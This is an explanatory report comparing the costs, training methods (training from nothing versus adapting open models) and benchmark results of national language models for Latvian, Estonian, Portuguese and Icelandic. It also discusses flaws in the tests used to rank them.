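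Olmo 3 has the most detailed records of computing use. Morrison and colleagues found that the whole family, a 7-billion-parameter model included, took 8.34 million H100-hours. The final runs used 1.49 million of those hours, and the other 82% went on trial runs, failures and comparisons of different settings. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $16.7 million, about six times the $2.75 million that people tend to quote for the model. That total excludes 4.9 million hours on half-chips like LUMI's, which the team used to generate training data.

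Experiments took up 68.5% of the computing in pretraining but more than 91% in every stage of post-training, where each final run is small and developers try many versions. For BLOOM, an older multilingual model, the final run used about 37% of the project's energy, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). As training has gained more stages, the final run has become a worse guide to a project's total computing.

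Frontier companies also use much of their research computing for experiments. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up only 10–23% of research computing at three large AI companies. The Estonian share was about 11%, so experiments do not necessarily widen the gap in relative terms, but they widen it greatly in dollars. Experiments that multiply computing by nine cost a university some tens of thousands of dollars and would cost a frontier company billions.

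Most of the national models described so far have also avoided the expense of training a model to reason at length before it answers. For the larger Olmo 3, post-training the reasoning version took 96,561 H100-hours, against 7,128 for the version that answers directly. The model had to write a huge number of attempted solutions, averaging over 10,000 tokens each, so that the training program could reward the correct ones. The chips that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time while those attempts were generated. At $2 per H100-hour, the difference is about $180,000, which is small compared with the cost of Olmo 3's pretraining but several times what EstLLM's entire programme would have cost.

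### People, text and users

For a small adaptation project, salaries easily exceed the price of computing. The EstLLM paper has ten authors. At the low wages the Slovak Academy of Sciences budgets for its corpus staff, ten people would cost about €170,000 a year, more than twice the top estimate for all of EstLLM's computing. Most of them presumably worked on it part-time, but Estonian researchers and programmers probably cost more than the Slovak staff.

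Training text can cost more than computing. Each year, Norway pays more than three times as much for newspaper articles as renting the computing for Tilde's final training run would cost.

Testing a model in a small language requires people who speak it, and often the tests do not exist yet. Lu and colleagues write that Singapore's developers had to create their own tests for languages such as Lao and Khmer. The Estonian team had 74 students compare pairs of answers, which took the typical student almost two and a half hours. The students received course credit, so the budget does not include their work, about 180 hours of skilled labor.

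Running the model for users also costs money. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. If 100,000 people each used 5,000 tokens a day, running EstLLM would take more computation than its final training run in under ten months. The actual cost would be higher than that computation suggests, because a public service has to keep processors ready even when nobody is using it. Renting a single H100 around the clock costs about $17,500 a year, more than twice the cost of EstLLM's final training run.

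Most of these costs recur with each new version. Lu and colleagues note that big commercial providers often replace their models within months to about a year, and that a government whose model falls behind can expect to lose users. EstLLM started from Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024 and was about two years old when the Estonian team published its results.

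## Is it better to train from nothing or to adapt an open model?

Judging by the Latvian and Estonian projects, training from nothing takes over a hundred times as much computing as adapting an open model, but it lets developers choose every training document and design detail themselves. Whether it also produces a better model depends first on how much text the language has.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training models with 2 billion parameters in eight languages, once from nothing and once from an existing multilingual model. The adapted models were ahead at first, and the models trained from nothing caught up only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. By comparison, Tilde collected 15.4 billion tokens of Estonian and 9.8 billion of Latvian.

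Larger models need even more text before training from nothing pays off. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of computation at which the two methods draw level:

operations at the crossover ≈ 1.11 million × parameters^1.65

The paper also gives a constant about nine times larger, but only the smaller one matches its results at 2 billion parameters. Dividing the computation at the crossover by six operations per parameter gives the number of tokens, about 500 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Tilde's Estonian collection is about one-thirtieth that size. The formula ignores repeated text, and a better starting model would presumably push the crossover higher.

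An experiment in Portuguese suggests how large the gap is below the crossover. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two models with the same design and about 1.1 billion parameters. The one trained from nothing scored 11.7 on a set of Portuguese tests. The other, which started from the mostly English model TinyLlama, scored 27.1 even though it was trained on only half as much Portuguese.

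This all but rules out training a capable model on Latvian or Estonian alone. Tilde got around the shortage by pooling 34 languages.

### Latvia: one new model for 34 languages

When languages are pooled, the large ones can crowd out the small ones. English and five other big Western European languages made up about 77% of EuroLLM's training data, while all the remaining European languages shared 9%, according to Bergmanis and colleagues. They tried to avoid this in Tilde's model, starting by balancing the tokeniser across 17 languages. English made up less than 5% of the tokeniser's sample text.

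Repeating the scarcer text for up to 2.5 passes raised eight languages, including Estonian and Lithuanian, to 26.1 billion tokens each, the amount Swedish had without repetition. Latvian reached only 22.9 billion after nearly 2.5 passes. English still had 17 times as much text as Latvian, down from about 40 times before repetition.

To reduce the remaining imbalance, the team changed the mix of languages during training:

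- **First 150 billion tokens:** an even mix of languages.
- **Next 1.35 trillion:** roughly the natural proportions, so that the model could learn from the larger and more varied text in the big languages.
- **Last 500 billion:** an even mix again.

The mix cannot have been perfectly even, because splitting the 650 billion tokens of the first and last phases equally among 34 languages would give each about 19 billion, and Maltese had only 1.1 billion even with repetition. Latvian had enough for an equal share, and if it got one, about four-fifths of its text went into those two phases.

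Bergmanis and colleagues credit this schedule for much of the model's success. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a second model without the schedule. Doing so would have doubled the project's cost.

### Cleaner Latvian, weaker knowledge

The team hired two professional editors for Latvian and two for Estonian, all native speakers, to mark errors in texts from three models of similar size. Tilde's model made fewer than one error per 100 words of Latvian, compared with about three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. It made slightly more errors in Estonian, but still only a little over half as many as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2.

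The samples were small, between about 2,100 and 4,000 words per model in each language, but the Latvian rates imply fewer than 27 errors in the text from Tilde's model and nearly 400 in the text from Gemma 2, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the editors read text from three pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to finished assistants. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024, and Google has since released two newer generations.

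Automatic tests of language ability gave similar results. Tilde's model picked a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one 99.0% of the time, compared with 95.7% to 96.7% for its three rivals. It also scored highest at answering questions about a passage.

It did worse on questions that required it to already know the answer. The table shows average scores across languages, including those of the Spanish model ALIA.

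| Model | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Questions about a passage | General knowledge, translated from English | School exams in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde's model | 2 | 84.7% | 59.9% | 66.6% |
| EuroLLM | 4 | 82.5% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| ALIA | 6.7 | 76.8% | 60.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 | not given | 79.5% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

Gemma 2 scored almost ten points higher than Tilde's model on general knowledge. The amount of training text does not seem to fully explain the gap, because EuroLLM and ALIA were trained on two to three times as much text as Tilde's model and scored no higher. Bergmanis and colleagues conclude that Gemma 2 must differ from the European models in some other important way, but do not identify it.

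The school exams are probably the fairer test for Europe, because the general-knowledge questions were written for Americans. Tilde's model beat the other two European models on the exams by about four points. Bergmanis and colleagues suggest that those two models either had learned too much about American topics or struggled with the harder language of untranslated questions.

The team also post-trained the model for translation. They gave EuroLLM the same extra training and scored both with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Tilde's model averaged 0.834, EuroLLM 0.825 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 0.842. That is a strong result for a model that Bergmanis and colleagues estimate to be about one-sixtieth the size of GPT-4.1. The gap between Tilde's model and GPT-4.1 was wider for translation out of English, at 0.843 against 0.865. Tilde's model was trained specifically for translation,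 whereas GPT-4.1 is a general assistant from 2025, and the scores don't measure how well Tilde's model would answer a question or draft a letter.

### Estonia: adding a language to Llama

The Estonian team, Dorkin and colleagues, adapted the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus, which already had much of this general knowledge. Less than a quarter of the text in the main training stage was Estonian.

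| Text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.5 | 27% |
| Estonian | 8.6 | 24% |
| Web documents with added instructions | 7.4 | 21% |
| English | 6.9 | 19% |
| Computer code | 3.3 | 9% |
| Total | 35.7 | 100% |

The English, code and mathematics are mainly for replay, which means continuing to train a model on the kinds of text it has already learned from. They may also help with Estonian directly, since training on mathematics and code can improve a model's reasoning in any language. Before the main stage, the team ran a warm-up on 12 billion tokens, 5% of them Estonian and 58% English, to make the change of language less abrupt.

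On the eight Estonian tests, Llama's average score rose from 54.0% to 69.5%, while Apertus's rose from 63.6% to 68.0%. The mean relative improvement per test was 30.4% for Llama and 7.8% for Apertus.

Apertus's smaller gain is not surprising. About 40% of its original training text was in languages other than English, so it was already better at Estonian. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) found the same pattern in nine models adapted to Québec French, where a model's gain depended strongly on how well it already handled the variety. The kind of text mattered more than the amount, and literature accounted for most of the improvement. In Norway's Mímir experiments, by contrast, adding only fiction seemed to make models worse. Novels may help more with a regional variety, whose everyday speech is rare in standard written text, than with a national standard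 language.

Llama had more room to improve, but that does not explain why it finished ahead. Its lead on the tests was only 1.5 points, but human judges also preferred the adapted Llama model. Dorkin and colleagues conclude that a model's initial ability in a language is a poor guide to its ability after adaptation. This conclusion rests on one pair of models, but it is a good reason for a national team to try several starting models before committing to one.

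### Why an adapted model forgets

Training on new text can destroy what a model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each training step adjusts the parameters to predict the current text better. If that text is all Estonian, nothing in it preserves the parameters the model uses to solve equations or write English.

In a controlled test, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*) adapted Llama 2 to Basque twice, once with Basque text alone and once with 20% English mixed in. To measure forgetting separately from knowledge of Basque, they invented puzzles that need no language. A typical puzzle shows three short lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and then a fourth list whose largest number the model must give.

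Before the training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 44.7% of these puzzles. After training on a mix of Basque and English it solved 43.4%, but after training on Basque alone it solved 20.1%. The score fell nearly to zero in the first few steps of Basque-only training and only partly recovered. The parameters changed more in the first ten steps of that training than in the entire run with English.

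Training on Basque alone also limited the model's gains in Basque. On Basque exams and reading tests, the mixed version scored 34.1% and the Basque-only version 28.9%, barely above the original model's 27.4%. But the two versions were almost equally good at predicting Basque text, which is what developers usually monitor during training, so a team that checked only that measure would have missed the problem.

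Elhady and colleagues also found that replaying English during only the first tenth of the training worked about as well for Basque as replaying it throughout. A small team could therefore use most of its computing power for its own language.

The result was similar for Estonian. When Dorkin and colleagues adapted Llama with Estonian text alone, its average on English tests fell from 76.9% to 67.0%, while the version trained on the full mixture scored 75.4%. The Estonian-only version also scored lower on the Estonian tests, at 64.1% against 69.5%.

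After post-training, the gap in Estonian grew, with the Estonian-only model averaging 51.0% and the other model 63.9%. Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama, which had no extra Estonian training, also scored 51.0%. One test exaggerates the gap. The Estonian-only model got 28% on two-option questions, where guessing would give about 50%, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. Without that test, the averages are 53.9% and 63.4%.

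The mixed version trained on several times as many tokens, and Dorkin and colleagues did not test the English, code, mathematics and instructions separately, so the comparison does not show that replay alone made the difference. Human judges had no significant overall preference between the two models, although they found the mixed version better at following a series of instructions. The Estonian-only version was better at translating from English into Estonian, but it scored about half as high as the mixed version when translating from Estonian into English.

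How much replay a project needs seems to depend on the starting model. For Llama 3.1, which was already much better at Basque than Llama 2, leaving out the English lowered the Basque test scores by only about one point. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes versions of the Chinese model Qwen adapted using only Portuguese data. The largest scored 59.2 on a set of tests, compared with 57.9 for a Qwen model of about the same size. Qwen was presumably already fairly good at Portuguese, so training on Portuguese alone was less disruptive. Leaving out English is much riskier for a language that the starting model can barely handle.

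### Adding back the skills of an assistant

After post-training, the Estonian team's model scored 57.6% on the Estonian tests, compared with 51.0% for Meta's instruction-following Llama. But it did worse than Meta's model on five of the six English tests.

The team then used a shortcut called chat-vector merging. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 both as a pretrained model and as a finished assistant. The two have the same number of parameters in the same arrangement, so it is possible to subtract one from the other. The difference, the "chat vector", is a record of everything that Meta's post-training changed:

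chat vector = Meta's assistant − Meta's pretrained model

merged model = Estonian model + α × chat vector

The number α sets how much of the change to add. Dorkin and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.5. Suppose one parameter is 0.20 in Meta's pretrained model, 0.26 in Meta's assistant and 0.31 in the Estonian model. Its value in the chat vector is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, and its merged value is 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.34. The team did this for all parameters except those that represent individual tokens. The merge takes only subtraction, multiplication and addition, with no further training.

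The effect was surprisingly large:

| Test | Meta's assistant | Estonian model before merging | Estonian model after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian average | 51.0% | 57.6% | 63.9% |
| Estonian grammar | 65.7% | 69.2% | 83.1% |
| Following instructions in Estonian | 38.0% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| English average | 68.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics in English | 77.1% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

Human judges also preferred the merged model in every category. Adding half of Meta's changes improved Estonian grammar by 14 points, even though Meta's assistant was poor at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues do not know why this works, but they suggest that the chat vector contains general patterns of reasoning and following instructions that do not depend on the language.

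Even after merging, the model did worse than Meta's assistant on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, scoring 36.4% against 52.4% in English and 37.9% against 43.7% in Estonian. The team did not test whether the merged model refuses dangerous requests in Estonian, and they warn against assuming that it has kept the original's safety training.

Only teams that adapt an open model can use this shortcut. A developer who trains from nothing has no finished assistant with matching parameters to borrow from, and must pay for all the post-training. Tilde released a pretrained model for others to build on and left a general assistant for future work.

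### Portugal: a national model on a European base

Portugal's project to adapt a model had more official backing. It received €5.5 million from the country's share of the EU's recovery funds and involved about 60 researchers at five universities, according to NOVA FCT (2026), the faculty that led it. UMinho, one of the other universities, expects a further €1.5 million by 2027. Portugal released the model, Amália, on 1 July 2026. The government wants it to power other software, such as a teaching assistant and a service for citizens, according to The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*.

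Portuguese is widely spoken, but European Portuguese has a similar problem. Brazil has many more speakers than Portugal and produces far more text, so most models write Brazilian Portuguese even when users ask for European Portuguese. The two differ even in everyday words, such as the word for train, which is "comboio" in Lisbon and "trem" in São Paulo.

*AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built AMALIA from the 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM. They collected 195 terabytes of material from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. After they removed Brazilian sites, duplicates, personal data and low-quality pages, 5.8 billion tokens remained. They mixed these with about 101 billion other tokens, 40 billion of which came from EuroLLM's training mixture.

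EuroLLM's developers publish their training data, so the Portuguese team could replay the original text, while the Estonian team had to guess what was in Llama's training data. The archive text made up only about 5% of Amália's training mixture, an even smaller share than Estonian had in EstLLM, although the EuroLLM text also includes some Portuguese.

The final training runs, including post-training, took about 26,000 hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $52,000, less than 1% of the initial €5.5 million budget. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center provided the computing in any case. Most of the budget must therefore have gone on other things, such as salaries, experiments, testing and adding the ability to handle images.

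The table compares Amália with its base model and two open-weight rivals. The first column shows how consistently each model writes European rather than Brazilian Portuguese when told to. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | European usage | Portuguese school exams | Knowledge of the language | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 9 billion parameters | 70.5 | 55.2 | 38.5 | 52.5 |
| Amália, 9 billion | 95.9 | 68.4 | 43.6 | 52.4 |
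| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 88.3 | 81.3 | 51.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 18.9 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 77.6 |

Amália writes the most consistently European Portuguese of all the models tested, which was the main aim. It also scored much higher than EuroLLM on the school exams. The archive text may not explain all of these gains, because Amália's post-training was also different and included many Portuguese answers written by Gemma 3.

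Amália's exam results look weaker next to those of the foreign models. Qwen 3 is slightly smaller and writes mostly Brazilian Portuguese, yet it scored 14 points higher on Portugal's school exams. Simplício and colleagues describe Amália as the best "fully open" model of its size, meaning one whose developers release the data and code as well as the parameters. That description is fair, but a school choosing a model would also consider Qwen and Gemma.

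These scores come from Amália's developers, who also built several of the tests. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers for European usage and knowledge of the language. An outside test gave a more mixed result. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, used Amália to classify whether 748 Reddit comments, translated into European Portuguese, expressed a moral attitude to authority. Its agreement with trained human readers was 0.71, close to the 0.75 and 0.77 of two open models eight to thirteen times its size.

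Pita then split the concept into simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comment judges someone in power, and combined the answers with a fixed rule. Amália's score fell by half, to 0.36, while the largest model stayed at 0.73. Amália had apparently based many of its correct answers on surface clues, such as general outrage or the mention of a president. The test covers only one concept, but it suggests that fluent European Portuguese can hide a compact model's poor comprehension.

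A shortage of European Portuguese text limited Amália, but more is already available. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a collection of 41 billion tokens from the web, seven times as much as the Amália team took from Arquivo.pt.

### Choosing between the routes

The published evidence does not show which route gives better language. Tilde compared its model with EuroLLM, ALIA and Gemma 2, and the Estonian benchmark comparisons do not include Tilde's model. Careful training from nothing clearly produces clean Latvian, but adaptation can produce clean text too. In a separate small test, the two Lithuanian models adapted from Llama 2 got only about one word in a hundred wrong.

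Training from nothing has a more certain advantage in the tokeniser. An adapted model normally keeps its original tokeniser, so it still needs extra tokens for the small language. Developers can replace part of the vocabulary. Kiulian, Polishko and colleagues (2024) did this for Ukrainian in *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual*, keeping the English pieces and replacing those of other languages with new Ukrainian ones. Each new piece started with the average of the values for the shorter pieces it replaced, and the model then needed only about 2 billion tokens of further training to learn to use them. With Gemma 2's large vocabulary, they designed a tokeniser that splits Ukrainian into no more pieces than English. The model becomes worse at every language whose pieces they removed, but this matters little to a national project.

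Adapting an open model is the safer choice for factual knowledge. Tilde's model had to learn its facts from 2 trillion tokens, while EstLLM began with what Llama had learned from over 15 trillion and lost only a little of it. Text quality also matters more when training from nothing. In *Dynaword* (2025), switching from an older collection of Danish text to a new one improved a model trained from nothing by 26%, but an adapted one by only 5.9%.

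The difference in computation is smaller if many countries use the resulting model. Tilde's run took about 157 times as much computation as EstLLM's, but less than five times as much per language when divided among its 34 languages. A country that wants a model only for itself can't spread the computation this way.

The strongest argument for training from nothing may be legal. Tilde can name the collections it used and explain how it filtered them, which helps it meet the transparency rules that the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Estonian team can do the same for the text it added, but not for the text Meta used. However, knowing what is in the data doesn't give a developer permission to use it, and Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that their web collections may include copyrighted material.

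A team that adapts a fully open model such as EuroLLM or Apertus gets much of the same clarity, and usually a simpler licence. The Llama version of EstLLM remains under Meta's licence, while the Apertus version has Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. So far, though, the more open version has performed worse. After merging, the Apertus version averaged 58.6% on the Estonian tests, about five points below the Llama version. Portugal may have lost more performance by choosing EuroLLM over Gemma or Qwen, but nobody has published a comparison of all three adapted in the same way.

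Training from nothing does not end dependence on foreign companies. About 65% of the data Tilde used to teach its model to translate was news articles paired with English translations generated by Gemma 2. For the post-training of Portugal's Amália, Gemma generated answers and Qwen generated the preferred solutions to mathematics problems. Replacing these models would take either a strong open European model or a lot of paid human writing.

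On present evidence, adapting an open model is the better use of a limited budget for a single small language. It also lets a team switch cheaply to a better base model when one appears, reusing its cleaned text, instructions and tests. But adaptation depends on someone continuing to publish good models, and Meta, Google and Alibaba can stop at any time. EuroLLM and Apertus exist because European teams paid to train them from nothing. If the large companies stopped, smaller projects could still turn to models from those teams and from Tilde.

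## How do national models compare with frontier systems?

Frontier models lead the general tests by a wide margin. The clearest figures are for Icelandic, because the Reykjavík company Miðeind gives many models the same six tests and publishes the results. In June 2025, a closed commercial model led the *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* with an average of 82.6 out of 100. The best open-weight model, which used the design of China's DeepSeek-V3, averaged 67.5.

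### The Icelandic scores

The table gives a selection of the June 2025 results. The last row is roughly what a model would get by guessing.

| Model | Average | Common sense | Finding errors | Inflection | Reading | Science | Icelandic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | 82.6 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 685 billion parameters | 67.5 | 75.9 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 27.2 |
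| Llama, 405 billion | 63.0 | 70.6 | 53.5 | 61.8 | 86.1 | 72.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.6 | 68.7 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 86.0 | 74.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.2 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 17.3 | 59.4 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the common-sense test, WinoGrande, a model picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. For the inflection test, it gives 300 adjective-noun pairs in all four cases, singular and plural. The reading and science questions are multiple choice. The knowledge test has about 1,900 questions on Icelandic history and culture, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia articles and people checked and corrected.

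The leading model beat the best open one by only 6 points in reading, where the passage contains the answer, but by 25 points in Icelandic knowledge. It still got only about half the marks for knowledge, and it was surprisingly weak at finding grammatical errors.

Models built for the Nordic languages did little better than guessing. Judging by their designs and sizes, two on the list appear to be Sweden's GPT-SW3, with about 21 billion parameters, and Finland's Viking, with 33 billion. They averaged 28.1 and 27.1, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair to Viking because every task requires a written answer and Viking, unlike GPT-SW3, had no instruction training. Both are also older than the leading models, but their results suggest that including Icelandic in the training text is not enough to make a model useful in Icelandic.

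On 21 November 2025, Miðeind announced that Google's Gemini 3 had taken first place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since then, so the 15-point gap, which dates from mid-2025, could be quite different now.

### What is wrong with the tests

Many Icelandic tests contain bad questions. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from 12 tests. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, marked each question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and very poor machine translation.

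The worst tests were English ones that had been machine-translated and not checked. The sample from one, HellaSwag, had no valid questions, and fewer than 10% were valid in a translation of the general-knowledge test MMLU. Two machine translations of the science test ARC had 20% and 55% valid questions. By contrast, the human translation of WinoGrande had no severely flawed questions.

Some mistranslated test questions favor models that work through English, which could place a national model lower than it deserves. In one reading question, the possible answers are places and the correct one is Turkey, but the Icelandic version has "kalkúnn", the bird. A model that effectively turns the Icelandic back into English would still find the answer, while one that takes the Icelandic at face value might reject it. The test's makers say that human experts translated it without machine translation,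 but Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt this, since no fluent translator would make that mistake.

Tests written by language models have different faults. One such test pairs an article about the Icelandic philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about which married couple had the son Sigurjón Nordal. The article does not mention anyone called Sigurjón, but the answer marked correct is Salvör's parents, so a model that points out the mistake gets no marks.

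Faults like these can easily reorder models with similar scores. Miðeind uses the better of the two ARC translations, in which about 7% of the questions are severely flawed. That would be nearly 80 questions in the full test. In June 2025, the models in second and third place averaged 80.31 and 80.21, and seven different answers on ARC would have been enough to swap them.

However, the faults do not explain the large gap between the leading model and the best open one. Leaving out ARC barely changes the gap, and leaving out the reading test as well widens it from 15 points to nearly 18.

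The other public leaderboard for Icelandic is EuroEval, which covers 18 European languages. It has used more of the badly translated tests than Miðeind has, but Ingimundarson and colleagues note that it labels several of them "unofficial", including HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and apparently leaves them out of its published ranking. The official Icelandic tests include WinoGrande and a set of questions whose makers never intended it as a benchmark. One question in that set asks for the capital of Bolivia, but the accompanying passage and answer are about Kim Jong-Un.

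Even a well-translated test can give inflated scores if a model has already seen the English answers. In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) trained two Icelandic models of the same design, each with 1 billion parameters. The one trained from scratch scored 59.2 on the Icelandic WinoGrande. The other, which started from an English model whose training data included 30,000 English WinoGrande questions with their answers, scored 78.7. Einarsson thinks those answers probably explain part of the higher score. Commercial models' scores of over 90 may be inflated in the same way, since the English questions are public.

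### Letting Estonians vote

Estonian researchers have also asked users to compare models. On a public website called the AI Barometer, visitors type any request in Estonian, get responses from two unnamed models side by side, and choose the better answer. The models include versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude as well as open ones, according to Narits in *Help choose the best Estonian-speaking AI*.

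The researchers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. It finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. On the scale that such websites normally use, the chance that a user prefers model A to model B is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

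Dorkin and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty in each model's score as a 95% interval. They drew 100 random samples from the votes, in which the same vote could appear more than once, and recalculated the scores each time. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own.

The table shows some of the open models in the snapshot, which Wizwand's *chatbot evaluation* dates to 19 February 2026. EstLLM appears twice because the team entered its Llama version both before and after merging in part of Meta's assistant.

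| Rank | Model | Parameters (billions) | Score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 685 | 1457 | 1429–1498 | 964 |
| 1 | Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 1442 | 1402–1478 | 729 |
| 1 | Gemma 3 | 27 | 1413 | 1375–1448 | 750 |
| 1 | EstLLM, merged | 8 | 1384 | 1337–1437 | 110 |
| 2 | EstLLM, before merging | 8 | 1376 | 1336–1415 | 541 |
| 4 | Llama 3.1 | 405 | 1358 | 1323–1396 | 624 |
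| 5 | EuroLLM | 9 | 1328 | 1296–1371 | 437 |
| 8 | Apertus | 8 | 1285 | 1239–1327 | 283 |

The merged EstLLM shares first rank with DeepSeek, a model 86 times its size, mainly because it had only 110 votes. With so few votes, its score has a wide interval that reaches 1437, just above the bottom of DeepSeek's at 1429. If it had the same upper margin as the version before merging, which had 541 votes, its interval would end at 1423 and it would rank second.

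This ranking method treats models as tied when their intervals overlap, but the votes may still be enough to show that one is better. DeepSeek leads the merged EstLLM by 73 points, and the margin of error on that lead is smaller than the two models' separate margins added together. If the errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the margin is about √(34.5² + 50²), or 61 points. DeepSeek's real lead would then be between 12 and 134 points, so Estonian users would prefer its answers between 52% and 68% of the time.

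The result for the earlier version of EstLLM is more reliable, and impressive for a model that cost so little to train. It scored about the same as a Llama model 50 times its size, and its whole interval lies above that of Apertus, a general model the same size as EstLLM.

The snapshot does not show how EstLLM compares with GPT, Gemini or Claude, because Dorkin and colleagues published scores only for open models. "First rank" almost certainly means first among open models, since all 20 published ranks follow exactly from those models' intervals, which would be very unlikely if the calculation had included strong commercial models.

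People did vote on the proprietary models. The website had collected about 15,000 votes, each comparing two of more than 50 models. That makes about 30,000 model appearances, and the 20 models in the published table account for only about a third of them. Publishing the remaining results would show how national models compare with frontier systems better than any new test would.

Votes on the AI Barometer also measure which answers people like, so a fluent but wrong answer could win. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 186 people to compare dictionary definitions with ones by GPT-5, without telling them which was which. According to Daily Baltic's *Users favored GPT-5 definitions in direct comparisons* (2026), they tended to prefer GPT-5's. But GPT-5 sometimes invented meanings for rare words. It defined "sabajas", which describes something that looks or moves like a tail, as a person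 who follows others around. Nine participants thought the two definitions of that word were equivalent, and seven preferred GPT-5's.

### Tests by the Estonian language institute

The Institute of the Estonian Language also runs its own leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ("yardstick for language models"), which has six tests on subjects such as idioms, terminology, general knowledge and resistance to propaganda. A model's overall score is the simple average of its scores on the tests it has been given. A model with 90 on five tests and 30 on the sixth would average 80, but it would average 90 if the institute had not yet run the sixth. Overall scores are therefore comparable only between models that have been given the same tests.

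The propaganda results matter for national models because most are built on open models. According to Best Marketing's *EKI* (2026), the institute warned in June 2026 that open models repeat Kremlin talking points, although models varied widely in how well they recognised propaganda. A government that adapts an open model would need to test for this problem itself, since training on Estonian text may not remove it.

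### Where small specialised models do well

Some jobs don't require a model that can write. Chatbots are decoders, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. An encoder reads a whole passage at once, so it can use the words on both sides of any word. During training, it learns to fill in hidden words.

To make an encoder useful, developers train it further on labelled examples of a single task. It can then sort documents by topic, mark names, find errors or pick out the part of a passage that answers a question. It can't hold a conversation or write a letter, and it needs new examples for each new task, but it is small enough to process millions of documents cheaply on a country's own machines.

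Einarsson compared 30 encoders on Icelandic. In one test, the models classified sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. Developers of such tests usually make the unacceptable sentences by deleting a word from an acceptable one or swapping two neighbouring words. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. The last column shows the estimated share of correct answers, assuming half the sentences are unacceptable and a model misclassifies both kinds equally often.

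| Encoder | Training | Score | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT-base | Over 1,800 languages | 50.1 | 75% |
| IceBERT | Icelandic | 73.6 | 87% |
| New model, 1 billion parameters | Icelandic, from nothing | 78.6 | 89% |
| New model, 1 billion parameters | English, then Icelandic | 80.9 | 90% |

IceBERT dates from 2022 and has only 163 million parameters, about half as many as mmBERT-base. Specialisation helped much less with other tasks, and multilingual encoders came close to IceBERT at finding names and labelling parts of speech. The general model in this comparison is also an encoder, so the 23-point gap is not evidence that IceBERT would beat a frontier chatbot.

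Training the largest new model took about 540 H100-hours, or roughly $1,100 at $2 an hour. Einarsson used 9 billion tokens of openly available Icelandic, over five times as many as Bergmanis and colleagues found for Tilde's model. The tokenisers differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Under the Chinchilla rule, 9 billion tokens would be enough to train a model with about 450 million parameters, which is still far too small for a general assistant.

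Einarsson cites earlier work by the makers of EuroEval, who found that on tasks like these, encoders can beat decoders (the type of model behind large chatbots) that are orders of magnitude larger. However, EuroEval trains each encoder on labelled examples of the task, while the decoders get only instructions and sometimes a few examples.

Miðeind's leaderboard allows a rough comparison with commercial models. Its error-detection test and one of Einarsson's both use sentences from the Icelandic Error Corpus, a collection of texts with their mistakes marked. In June 2025, the best model on Miðeind's version got 74.5% of sentences correct. On Einarsson's version, IceBERT scored 47.1 and the best new encoder scored 55.0, which would be about 74% and 78% of sentences correct under the table's assumptions.

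An encoder that costs about $1,100 to train seems to have been at least as good as the best commercial models of mid-2025. The evidence is weak because Miðeind's test has only 200 sentences, which gives its scores a margin of error of about 6 points, and because the two tests used different sentences. A fair test would use the same sentences for the encoders and current frontier models.

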